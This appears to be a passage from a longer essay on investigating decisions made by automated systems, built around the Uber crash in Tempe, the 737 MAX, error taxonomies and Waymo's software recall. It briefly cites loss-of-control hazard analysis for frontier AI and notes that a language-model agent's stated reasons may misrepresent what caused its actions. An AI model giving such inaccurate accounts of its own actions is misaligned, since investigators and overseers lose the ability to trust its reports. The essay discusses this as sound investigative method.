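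Suppose a car uses a neural network to decide when to change lanes. The early steps of STPA are much the same as for conventional software. The analyst can list "moves left while a motorcycle is alongside" as an unsafe control action before anyone has trained the network. It is harder to work out why the car might do this. Conventional software may have a variable that records whether the next lane is clear, and an engineer can trace how it came to be wrong. A network may have nothing equivalent, or may have it in a form that nobody can find. The analyst then has to rely on experiments, such as moving the motorcycle around in a simulator until the decision changes. These can establish when the car makes the mistake without explaining why.

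The ISO sum is better in this respect, because an engineer can estimate an error probability by testing, without looking inside the system. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the test scenes resemble the road. If the simulator has no motorcycles with their headlights off, the estimated error probability for motorcycles will be too low.

Researchers have also applied STPA beyond vehicles, to general-purpose AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the four types of unsafe control action to the most capable AI systems and finds several unsafe possibilities for each control action. It works through four of them as illustrations and does not claim that they are the most important, so it shows that analysts can apply the method but not yet that the method finds the important hazards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading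 to Loss of Control* (2025) argues, as Leveson does for aircraft, that an AI system's surroundings and state can combine to produce an unsafe action even when every component in the control loop is working properly.

When engineers cannot explain a learned decision, they can still put a conventional check around it. In the lane-changing example, a few lines of ordinary code could block the manoeuvre whenever the radar detects something alongside. This is a sensible precaution, but the check is also a controller, so the analyst has to put it through the same steps as everything else. Its process model can be wrong about what is alongside, and it could stop the car from swerving to avoid a lorry, much as the A320's interlock stopped the crew from using reverse thrust.

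## Investigating an accident in which nothing broke

An accident investigator usually starts with the hardware, because a broken part is the easiest cause to find and prove. If every part worked, the investigator checks whether the system behaved as its specification required, and then whether that specification suited the situation. The investigator then reconstructs what the system registered about its surroundings and what it predicted would happen, and finally tests which changes would have led to a different outcome.

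A fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, can illustrate all five steps. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The car, a converted Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about the 45 mph speed limit, with a supervisor behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is unusually detailed about what the car did and when.

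### The car and its instructions

Investigators examined the Volvo's brakes, lights, suspension, electrical systems, wheels and tyres and found no defect that could have affected its performance. Uber's driving system sensed the road with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The investigators then had to compare the car's behaviour with its instructions, most importantly those for emergencies. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking beyond set limits. The limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) of 5 m/s³.

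When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, a feature Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The supervisor could take over, but she got no alert when the second began. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked as hard as they allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

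At Tempe the system followed this sequence exactly, so comparing its behaviour with the specification revealed no fault either. Oddly, though, the specification meant that a car would brake hard for a hazard it recognised in good time but hardly brake at all for one it recognised late.

Uber said it used the one-second wait because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. That was a reasonable concern. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. In a real emergency, the company relied on the supervisor, who was supposed to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake pedal.

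### The instructions and the road

Herzberg was crossing about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk, at a place where signs told pedestrians not to cross. Arizona law required her to give way to traffic, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any road.

Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from its label. Each label came with typical goals, so the software normally predicted that an object labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from their observed movement, and only if it had kept labelling them as a pedestrian. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

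Uber's software was not designed to anticipate pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, which made it a poor fit for city streets. There is evidence that people at Uber knew before the crash that pedestrians crossed this way. Supervisors told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber had trained them for this with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Uber's cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times. The central reservation had brick paths across it that looked like a footpath, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash.

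Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two companies said this was because both sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. By December 2018 Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority, so both systems could run together.

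### What the car registered

For the reconstruction, Uber gave the investigators its recorded data and a playback of what the sensors had picked up. The table condenses the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg for the first time |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | Treated as a new object |
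| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Treated as a new object |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Treated as a new object |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her to the right |
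| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer possible; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Wait ends; alert sounds; gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Supervisor takes the wheel |

The supervisor braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The system had slowed the car slightly before the impact, but for a planned right turn, not in response to Herzberg.

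The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision. Two positions a short time apart are enough to calculate any object's speed and direction, but each time the software changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions and started again. For most of the five seconds, it alternated between predicting that she would stay still and predicting that she would travel along the next lane, while she walked steadily across the road.

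The entry at 1.5 seconds shows how much this mattered. Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right, but the system predicted that she would stay where she was, so it planned to pass her on the right.

The NTSB can explain the predictions fully because they followed from rules that engineers had written, but it explains much less about the labels. In one passage it attributes the system's failure to classify the woman with the bicycle as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk, but elsewhere it says only that identifying objects is challenging for any such system. Although investigators had the manufacturer's full cooperation and a complete recording, the findings do not explain why the software labelled her as a vehicle 4.2 seconds before impact and as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds.

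### What would have changed the outcome

The cost of the one-second wait can be estimated with school physics. The car was travelling at about 19 m/s with 1.2 seconds to go, so it had 22.8 metres left. If it had braked at 7 m/s² at once:

impact speed = √(19² − 2 × 7 × 22.8) ≈ 6.5 m/s

After a one-second wait at constant speed, only 3.8 metres remain:

impact speed = √(19² − 2 × 7 × 3.8) ≈ 17.5 m/s

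On these figures, the wait raised the impact speed by 11 m/s, or about 25 mph. This calculation treats the brakes as reaching full force instantly, which Uber's jerk limit prevented. At that limit, 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², longer than the time available. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³. The next table gives the result for each limit.

| How quickly braking builds up | Impact speed if braking starts at once | Impact speed after a one-second wait |
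|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 6.5 m/s | 17.5 m/s |
| At 20 m/s³ (Uber's later limit) | 9.4 m/s | 18.6 m/s |
| At 5 m/s³ (the limit at the time) | 14.8 m/s | 18.9 m/s |

With the limit in force that night, the wait raised the impact speed by about 4 m/s. The real car hit Herzberg at 17.4 m/s, slightly below the figures for a late start, because it was already slowing for its turn.

Every figure in the middle column also depends on the car braking for a collision it could not prevent, which its instructions did not allow. Stopping from 19 m/s at 7 m/s² takes almost 26 metres, and the car had less than 23. Removing only the wait would therefore have produced an earlier alert and an earlier gentle slowdown, but no hard braking. The effects of the wait, the jerk limit and the rule against braking to reduce severity depended on one another, so an investigator who tested only one of them would underestimate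 its importance.

The Volvo could brake harder than its software allowed. Tempe police found that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it would have stopped in 20 metres, just short of Herzberg, if braking had begun within about 0.15 seconds.

Braking delays a car's arrival as well as reducing its impact speed. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (0.64 metres) to get clear, according to Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. Instant braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car by about 0.6 seconds. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have covered more than 0.8 metres in that time, so the car might have missed her. With the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the delay would have been only a tenth of a second, too short for her to get clear.

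The same effect explains most of the results of a simulation that Volvo ran for the NTSB. Volvo's engineers varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle in 20 ways and calculated what the car's original emergency braking system would have done. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 runs, the car missed her because she had time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

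This result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo was assessing its own product. The car was also going slightly faster than Volvo's stated limit for the system, 43 mph, and the three collisions imply a speed reduction of more than 33 mph, when the stated limit for pedestrians was 28 mph. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, provided better evidence with a physical test. It drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

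Uber ran a simulation too, with its software from September 2018. This version labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to prevent the collision. That shows the new software could handle this crash, but because its engineers had written it after studying the crash, the simulation is much weaker evidence of how it would handle another unusual pedestrian.

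The final step was to ask whether an attentive supervisor could have prevented the crash. The car was coming out of a curve when the radar first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve tend not to look beyond their own lane, so the NTSB counted the time available to an attentive driver from when the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. It concluded that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time.

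This is a cautious estimate. It appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time to impact, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at constant speed. Full braking could therefore have started as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact. The supervisor looked up about one second before impact, so even by this calculation she was slightly too late, before allowing for any time to react.

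### The probable cause

The NTSB closes each investigation with a formal statement of probable cause. For the Tempe crash, the agency named the supervisor's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The agency also listed contributing factors at Uber's self-driving division, which had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, oversaw its supervisors ineffectively, and lacked adequate means of dealing with their complacency about the automation. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

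There is strong evidence for the part about the supervisor. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and a camera in the car recorded her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

The evidence about Uber is also strong. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one. Its cameras could have revealed the phone use, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The checks they did make found that 18 supervisors had broken the phone rule in roughly the ten months before the crash. The division had no safety department and no manager responsible only for safety. Macrae, who reanalysed the crash from 48 official, corporate and press documents, adds that new software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track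 tests, and that staff who noticed a safety problem had no power to halt testing.

The statement does not include the machine's own decisions. It covers the discarded tracking history, the absent crossing goal and the one-second wait only indirectly, through Uber's risk assessment. The agency reasons that a system under development will make mistakes, so the developer must put enough safeguards around it. That reasoning is fair for a test car with someone at the wheel, but it would not work for a car with nobody in it, where an investigator would have to name the decision itself, or the design behind it, as the cause.

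The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law prevents anyone from using its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages.

### When a part did break: the Boeing 737 MAX

The first step of an investigation sometimes does find a broken part, and investigators may then stop too soon. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty reading of the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) triggered MCAS, a system Boeing had added to push the nose down when the aircraft came close to a stall.

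*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes three conditions for MCAS to act: the angle of attack had to be above a threshold, the autopilot had to be off, and the flaps had to be fully retracted. While all three held, the system repeatedly trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds at a time. When the angle of attack reading was false, MCAS could do this to an aircraft that was not stalling while still working as its designers had specified.

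Boeing's designers had expected pilots to handle any such fault with the standard checklist for runaway trim. But the same bad sensor also caused many other alarms and false instrument readings, and the crews were trying to make sense of those when the nose started to drop.

Both accidents involved a broken sensor, so, like the Learjet 60 crash, they fall outside the strict definition of a bad decision. But Boeing's correction shows that the logic was also a problem. The new version acts only if the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once for each high reading. A working sensor would have prevented the accidents, and the new logic most likely would have too, even with the broken sensor. An investigator who blamed only the sensor would have recommended a more reliable one and left the logic unchanged.

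Researchers who study how people work with automation disagree about whether to call this a failure of the automation. The argument grew out of a nuclear simulator experiment in which a valve stuck. Critics objected that the valve had failed and the automation had not, so the experiment could not show how operators respond to automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, replied that this definition was too narrow, and that counting every human misunderstanding as an automation failure would be too broad. They proposed a list of failure types in between:

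- elementary failures, such as a loss of power or a programming error
- systemic failures, in which parts of the automation combine badly, receive bad inputs, or work as intended in conditions they were not designed for
- breakdowns between the automation and the people using it, such as hidden modes of operation
- human and organisational slips, which they kept separate from the other three.

The 737 MAX belongs mainly under systemic failures. So do Warsaw and Tempe, where nothing broke at all.

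Their journal invited replies and published 15. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, endorsed the systemic category but thought the boundary should be wider. She attributed the 737 MAX accident to a failed sensor and to Boeing's failure to draw attention to the new automation and its behavior, which would place part of the cause in the company rather than the aircraft.

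Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, objected that the list mixed causes with effects and blamed operators for slips caused by bad design. She added that nobody had shown that the different types of failure affect people differently. In their response to the replies, Skraaning and Jamieson rejected the charge of blaming operators, because their list already linked most of the slips to poor usability, training, workload or company policy. They accepted that the evidence on human performance was missing and said they were now running experiments to collect it. One of the replies reported a review of 164 studies of automated driving that found only two using a systemic failure, which helps to explain the gap.

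Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, thought the classification was a distraction. He argued that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface tells people what the automation is doing, both when it has failed and when it is performing as designed. This is good advice for a designer but less useful to someone investigating the Tempe crash. The interface there gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact, but a better warning would not have explained why the software lost track of a pedestrian.

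In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) raises the objection that matters most in practice for an investigator. She argues that the label given to an accident affects what people investigate. "Automation failure" leads them to inspect the technology and how its makers tested it, while "human performance challenges" leads them to inspect the operator. Neither phrase leads them to examine the company's managers or the regulator. She suggests giving one event several labels, so that the people responsible for each part have to talk to each other.

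The broader definition suits cases like the 737 MAX and has few drawbacks for the investigator. The narrow definition is still useful during the hardware inspection, when it matters whether a part met its specification, but it becomes misleading when a company uses it as a conclusion. Skraaning and Jamieson complain about designers who define a system so narrowly that they can claim the automation "hasn't failed", a claim that would have been literally true at Tempe.

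### Judging a decision after the event

Investigators of human error have long had to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning the outcome. The Tempe timeline follows only one of the objects the car was tracking, so someone who reads it knowing the outcome will see the changing labels as an obvious warning. But if labels often changed for parked cars and bushes without any consequence, a change was a weak signal at the time. An investigator would need to know how often labels changed on ordinary trips, and the NTSB does not give that figure.

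The best protection against hindsight bias is evidence from before the accident. Uber's training with jaywalking dummies shows that the company had foreseen the hazard, so criticising its software for ignoring such pedestrians does not depend on hindsight. The visibility tests are weaker evidence. A police officer driving the same car at night could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away, but the car was moving at 5 mph and the officer knew that somebody would be there.

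For human operators, investigators also use the idea of local rationality. People rarely set out to have an accident, so what they did must have made sense to them, given what they knew, what they were trying to do and where their attention was. Investigators try to find out why it made sense. For example, they ask what a pilot was looking at when a tailwind went unnoticed, rather than concluding that the pilot should have noticed it.

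*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) warns of a close parallel in machines, automation that takes actions appropriate to its model of the world when the actual world is different. An investigator can ask whether an action fitted the system's process model. At Tempe, the car's behaviour did fit its model until 1.2 seconds before impact, but the model was wrong. It placed a stationary object in another lane, which gave the car no reason to brake. After that point the system had registered something directly in its path, so the model was right in the one respect that mattered, and the fault was in the rule for choosing what to do. A better camera might have helped with the first part of the sequence but not with the second.

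The parallel is limited because a person's reasons can surprise an investigator, while software with written rules will always turn out to have followed them. Finding that the software's action "made sense" under its rules therefore explains very little. It is more useful to ask the engineers why the rule made sense to them. Uber's answer about false alarms is the sort of explanation that the idea of local rationality was meant to bring out.

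The method can also reveal what the machine lacked. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching the signal that MCAS received. The reading indicated a near-stall from the beginning of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. Anyone who understood flying would have concluded that the sensor was broken. MCAS could not detect the fault because none of its three conditions checked whether the aircraft was climbing.

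### Evidence in place of an interview

Investigators usually learn a person's reasons by asking, but interviews are less reliable than they seem. In the Tempe case, the supervisor told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed that nobody had touched it for about 19 minutes. Witnesses can also wrongly excuse the machine. Cooke describes an experiment in which a person posing as an AI teammate made comprehension errors, and some participants decided that they were at fault because the AI ought to know better.

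When the operator is a machine, investigators first turn to its log in place of a witness's account. This avoids the memory lapses and defensiveness of a human witness, but the log contains only what its designers chose to record. Volvo's safety module held no data on what the car's original emergency braking system had detected, because Uber's system had turned that braking system off. A recording can also give a false impression of what a person could have seen. In the dashboard video, Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour found considerably better visibility than the video suggests. If they had relied on the video, they might have concluded that no human driver could have avoided her.

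The second substitute is to run the decision again. Volvo's 20 variations are a simple example of counterfactual simulation, in which engineers change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. An investigator with the original software and sensor data could go further at Tempe and fix one fault at a time, either by keeping the tracking history and leaving the labels as they were, or by correcting the labels and leaving the history rule alone. That would show which fault mattered more. The published simulations do not separate the two, because Uber's later software had changed both. Replaying a recording is also limited because once the simulated car brakes, it is no longer where the real car was, and someone has to decide what the pedestrian would have done next. Volvo assumed she would carry on in a straight line at the same speed.

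Software agents built on language models offer a third kind of evidence, since they can produce explanations of their actions. Some write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator can question any of them afterwards. These explanations are also model output and may not reflect what actually caused the action. If an agent's stated reason for deleting a file was that the file was a duplicate, the investigator can run the task again with a file that is plainly not a duplicate. If the agent deletes that file too, the stated reason was at best incomplete. An investigator can't rerun a human operator's decision in this way, because the operator would remember the first time.

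Many agents' outputs are partly random, so a single replay proves little. Suppose an agent takes the harmful action in 30 of 100 runs of the original scenario and in 27 of 100 runs with the fact changed. That difference could easily be chance, so it gives the investigator no good reason to think the fact mattered. A fall from 30 to 3 would be convincing evidence that it did. These tests require the exact version of the model, its instructions and everything it had read up to that point, so a company that retires or updates the model without keeping a copy destroys the best evidence.

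## Classifying the error and comparing its kind with human error

Researchers have sorted human errors into types since the 1960s. Knowing an error's type helps people choose a remedy. For example, training helps an air traffic controller who overlooks aircraft on a radar screen, but not one who correctly follows a bad procedure. Psychologists defined most of the types by what happens in a person's mind, so it is not obvious which apply to a machine.

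### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. A driver who means to brake but presses the accelerator has made a slip, because the plan was right and the action went wrong. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to switch on the headlights. In a mistake, the driver acts as planned but the plan is wrong, as when someone pulls out into a gap that is too short. A violation is deliberately breaking a rule, such as driving through a red light to save time.

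Reason drew on an earlier scheme by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, describes the scheme, which distinguishes three levels of behaviour by how much conscious thought they need. At the skill level, a driver steers round a familiar bend without thinking. At the rule level, the driver recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, such as stopping at an amber light if there is room. At the knowledge level, no stored rule fits, perhaps because the lights are red in every direction, and the driver has to think through what to do.

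Reason placed slips and lapses at the skill-based level and mistakes at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. In a rule-based mistake, a person applies a good rule in the wrong situation or applies a bad rule. A knowledge-based mistake comes from incomplete or inaccurate understanding, or from biased reasoning.

Both schemes concentrate on the person at the controls. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed for aviation accidents, puts three further levels behind that person:

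- unsafe acts, which are decision errors, skill-based errors, perceptual errors and violations
- preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue, bad weather or a confusing display
- unsafe supervision, such as a manager who knows about a problem and leaves it alone
- organisational influences, such as budgets, staffing and culture.

An investigator begins with the unsafe act and keeps asking why, working down the list.

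### 5,011 air traffic control reports

In *Examining ATC Operational Errors Using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2005), FAA researchers Scarborough, Bailey and Pounds applied HFACS to 5,011 reports of air traffic control errors from 1998 to 2002. Most of the errors were cases in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. The FAA's report form had a checklist of possible causes. Two air traffic specialists, each with more than 15 years' experience, assigned 48 of its items to HFACS categories, and the researchers then counted how often the reports cited each item.

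The reports listed 10,754 causal factors. The researchers dropped 1,350 because the form had only "other" ticked. They classified 8,093 (86%) of the remaining 9,404 as skill-based errors and 1,311 (14%) as decision errors. They concluded that software to help controllers make decisions would address only the decision errors, and that training should give more attention to habits such as scanning the screen.

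That conclusion is less secure than the percentages suggest, because the specialists classified the items on the form, not the incidents themselves. The most common item, with 2,396 entries, was failure to project the future status of displayed data. They labelled it skill-based, but failing to foresee where two aircraft will be in two minutes could just as well be an error of judgement. The same is true of failure to comprehend displayed data, which had 1,205 entries. If both items are counted as decision errors, the share of decision errors rises from 14% to 52%. The two specialists agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But agreement does not show that the labels were right, and each specialist had already done the same task separately a week earlier, after which the two met to discuss any problems.

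None of the 5,011 reports lists supervision, organisation or preconditions such as fatigue as a cause. Scarborough and colleagues explain that the form had nowhere to record them. The reports therefore cannot show how many of the errors controllers' managers contributed to, if any.

### Trying the categories on machines

*Human Drivers and Automated Vehicles Team Up* (Chajmowicz, van Elslande and colleagues, 2024) offers the most useful starting point for classifying machine errors. It separates a failure in a driving function, such as not detecting a pedestrian, from the factor that explains the failure, such as drowsiness. An automated driver has to perform the same functions as a person, so it can fail at any of them, but different factors explain its failures, such as an out-of-date map or poor training data.

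The next table pairs each category of human error with a machine example. The slip example comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of language models, and the cockpit door example comes from van Paassen and colleagues, who applied Rasmussen's levels to automation.

| Human category | Nearest machine case | Does the category transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual error | A Tesla in Mountain View, California, took the edge of a dividing area between two roads for its lane line and steered into a barrier (2018) | Yes |
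| Slip | Language models worked out the right answer, then wrote down a different one (2026) | Yes, for language models |
| Lapse | Uber's software at Tempe discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it relabelled her (2018) | Loosely, since engineers designed it to discard them |
| Rule-based mistake | A Boeing 737 MAX cockpit door opened by design when the cabin lost pressure, and blocked a lavatory door (2024) | Yes |
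| Wrong prediction | Two Waymo cars misjudged how a towed pickup would move (2023) | Yes |
| Knowledge-based mistake | MCAS could not reason that an aircraft climbing normally was probably not stalling (2018) | Disputed |
| Violation | Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses, which led to a recall (2025) | Disputed |
| Fatigue, intoxication | None, though mud on a sensor also degrades driving | No |

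Of the categories of human error, rule-based mistakes are the easiest to apply to automation, because much automation consists of conditions and actions that somebody wrote down. The cockpit door followed a sensible rule for a loss of pressure, but its designers had apparently not foreseen the side effect.

People and machines also both make wrong predictions. Companies that test automated cars in California must report each time the car or its supervisor ends automated driving. Chajmowicz and colleagues reviewed more than 8,000 such reports for 2022, a year with fewer than 150 reported collisions. Nearly 25% of the reports involved hardware or software malfunctions, and about 20% involved misjudgement of other road users or the surroundings. These shares are approximate because the companies describe the events in their own words, but they suggest that most of the events did not involve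 a malfunction.

Slips are harder to classify. Van Paassen and colleagues match people's skill-based errors with failures of sensors, actuators and data transmission. These are mostly component failures, so few of the bad decisions made by conventional software would count as slips. Their conclusion that current automation has no equivalent of the knowledge level was reasonable for MCAS and for cars in 2024. It no longer holds for language models, which can reason, well or badly, about problems that nobody gave them a rule for.

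Violations cause the most disagreement. HFACS defines them as wilful departures from known rules, so to commit one a machine would have to represent the rule and override it. If a car speeds because its engineers designed it to keep up with traffic, the violation is theirs. If it learned to speed from recordings of human drivers, perhaps nobody decided that it should. The definition fits best when a software agent has the rule in its written instructions, refers to it while planning and breaks it anyway, but whether even that is wilful depends on whether one thinks such a system can have intentions.

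Chajmowicz and colleagues avoid the problem by including disregard of safety rules only when it happens "by mistake". They also include a case that the human schemes lack, in which a car follows road rules so strictly that it cannot move forward. In the California reports, some cars blocked traffic to avoid a minor infringement.

Even researchers who designed a classification scheme can find it hard to apply consistently. One team writes in one passage that the Tesla at Mountain View failed to plan a safe path, and in another that it misjudged the layout of the road. Both descriptions are fair, because the car misread worn markings and then, after losing track of the vehicle ahead, accelerated towards the barrier.

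### How many human errors would machines repeat?

If automation eliminates some kinds of human error while others carry over, researchers should be able to estimate how many crashes it would prevent. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, attempted this in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020). They used a federal survey in which investigators had recorded the chain of events behind each crash.

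The survey covered 5,471 police-reported crashes between 2005 and 2007. According to Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, all of them happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, and in each one somebody called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing. The researchers weighted the sample to represent about 2.2 million crashes and sorted the driver-related factors into five categories.

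| Category | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, blocked view, late recognition | 23% (no other category involved) |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Driving too fast for conditions, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Wrong or inadequate evasive action, overcorrection | 23% |
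| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's next move | 17% |

The last three figures leave out crashes already counted in the first two rows, and they overlap, because one crash can have several factors.

The researchers then imagined that every vehicle drove itself, had perfect sensors and could never be drunk or asleep. That would prevent the crashes in the first two rows, or 33% of the total. The other 67% could remain if the cars planned, predicted and manoeuvred as people do. Mueller and colleagues stress that speeding and illegal manoeuvres mostly reflect drivers' preferences rather than failures of perception. A car that shared those preferences would therefore repeat many of the crashes even with perfect sensors. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) recommends that automated cars drive more slowly than a person would where there are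 many pedestrians or visibility is poor, regardless of the rider's preference.

News reports tended to present this as a forecast that automation would prevent only a third of crashes. PAVE (2020), a coalition that includes self-driving companies, objected that its members could program cars never to speed or break traffic laws, and that such behaviour accounted for 38% of crashes in the study. PAVE added this to the 34% that an early version of the study gave for sensing and incapacitation, for a total of 72%.

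PAVE was right that the study's result depends mostly on the assumption of human priorities. But PAVE's own figure is too generous, because it treats every crash that involved speeding as one that lawful driving would have prevented. The survey's category of driving too fast also covered speeds that were excessive for the conditions, not just speeds above the limit. In one of Mueller's examples, a Toyota Camry took a wet downhill bend at close to the speed limit, slid on standing water and hit a utility pole. Investigators blamed the rear tyres, which had no tread left, and listed excessive speed for the conditions as an associated factor. A car programmed to obey the limit could have crashed in the same way.

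The study's 33% is probably too low even on its own assumptions. If a driver was both distracted and speeding, the study counts the crash as one that would still happen, although perfect sensing might have prevented it. The survey also left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk and sleepy drivers are most common.

Six years later, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. This figure covers one company's cars among human drivers, so it doesn't measure the share of crashes that a fully automated road system would prevent. But a car with human priorities and better sensors would be unlikely to do so well.

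The types of crash suggest the same thing. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles in which crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. People misjudge gaps and run red lights at intersections, so the cars seem to have avoided many errors of prediction and planning as well as sensing. The paper also cites an analysis of California reports from 2014 to 2017, when most collisions involved another driver rear-ending an automated car that was stopped or nearly stopped. These collisions are hard to classify under either Reason's categories or the institute's, because the driver behind made the obvious error but a car that stopped unexpectedly may have contributed.

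### The same policy in every car

These schemes classify one error at a time, so they omit the largest difference between human and machine error. Every car with the same software has the same policy, the procedure that turns a situation into an action.

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared center turn lane. The pickup's front wheels, now at the rear, were turned to one side, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car with no passengers came up behind in that lane and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another empty Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

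In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo explained that its software had predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because the two vehicles' directions did not match. The company began installing a correction nine days after the collisions and filed a recall in February 2024. The US road safety regulator's recall form has fields for the number of units a defect may affect, the percentage of them that have it and its cause. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), these fields contain "444", "100 %" and "NR" ("Not Reported").

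Manufacturers often recall thousands of vehicles to find the few with a bad mechanical part. Waymo had no good units to separate from bad ones, because all 444 had the software. The company called such encounters "exceptionally rare", which is plausible, but their rarity did not protect the second car, because the tow truck was still on the road and both cars had the same policy.

A simple calculation shows how much this changes the pattern of errors. Suppose 20 human drivers each come across the same awkward tow truck, and each has a 5% chance of hitting it regardless of what the others do. Then suppose 20 identical cars come across it instead. Their policy always produces the same action here, and there is a 5% chance that the action is wrong. The expected number of errors is the same for both groups:

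20 × 0.05 = 1

For the human drivers, the chance of exactly k errors is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k drivers out of 20. For the cars there are only two possible results, 20 errors or none.

| Number of errors in 20 encounters | Independent drivers | Identical cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 95% |
| 1 to 9 | 64% | 0% |
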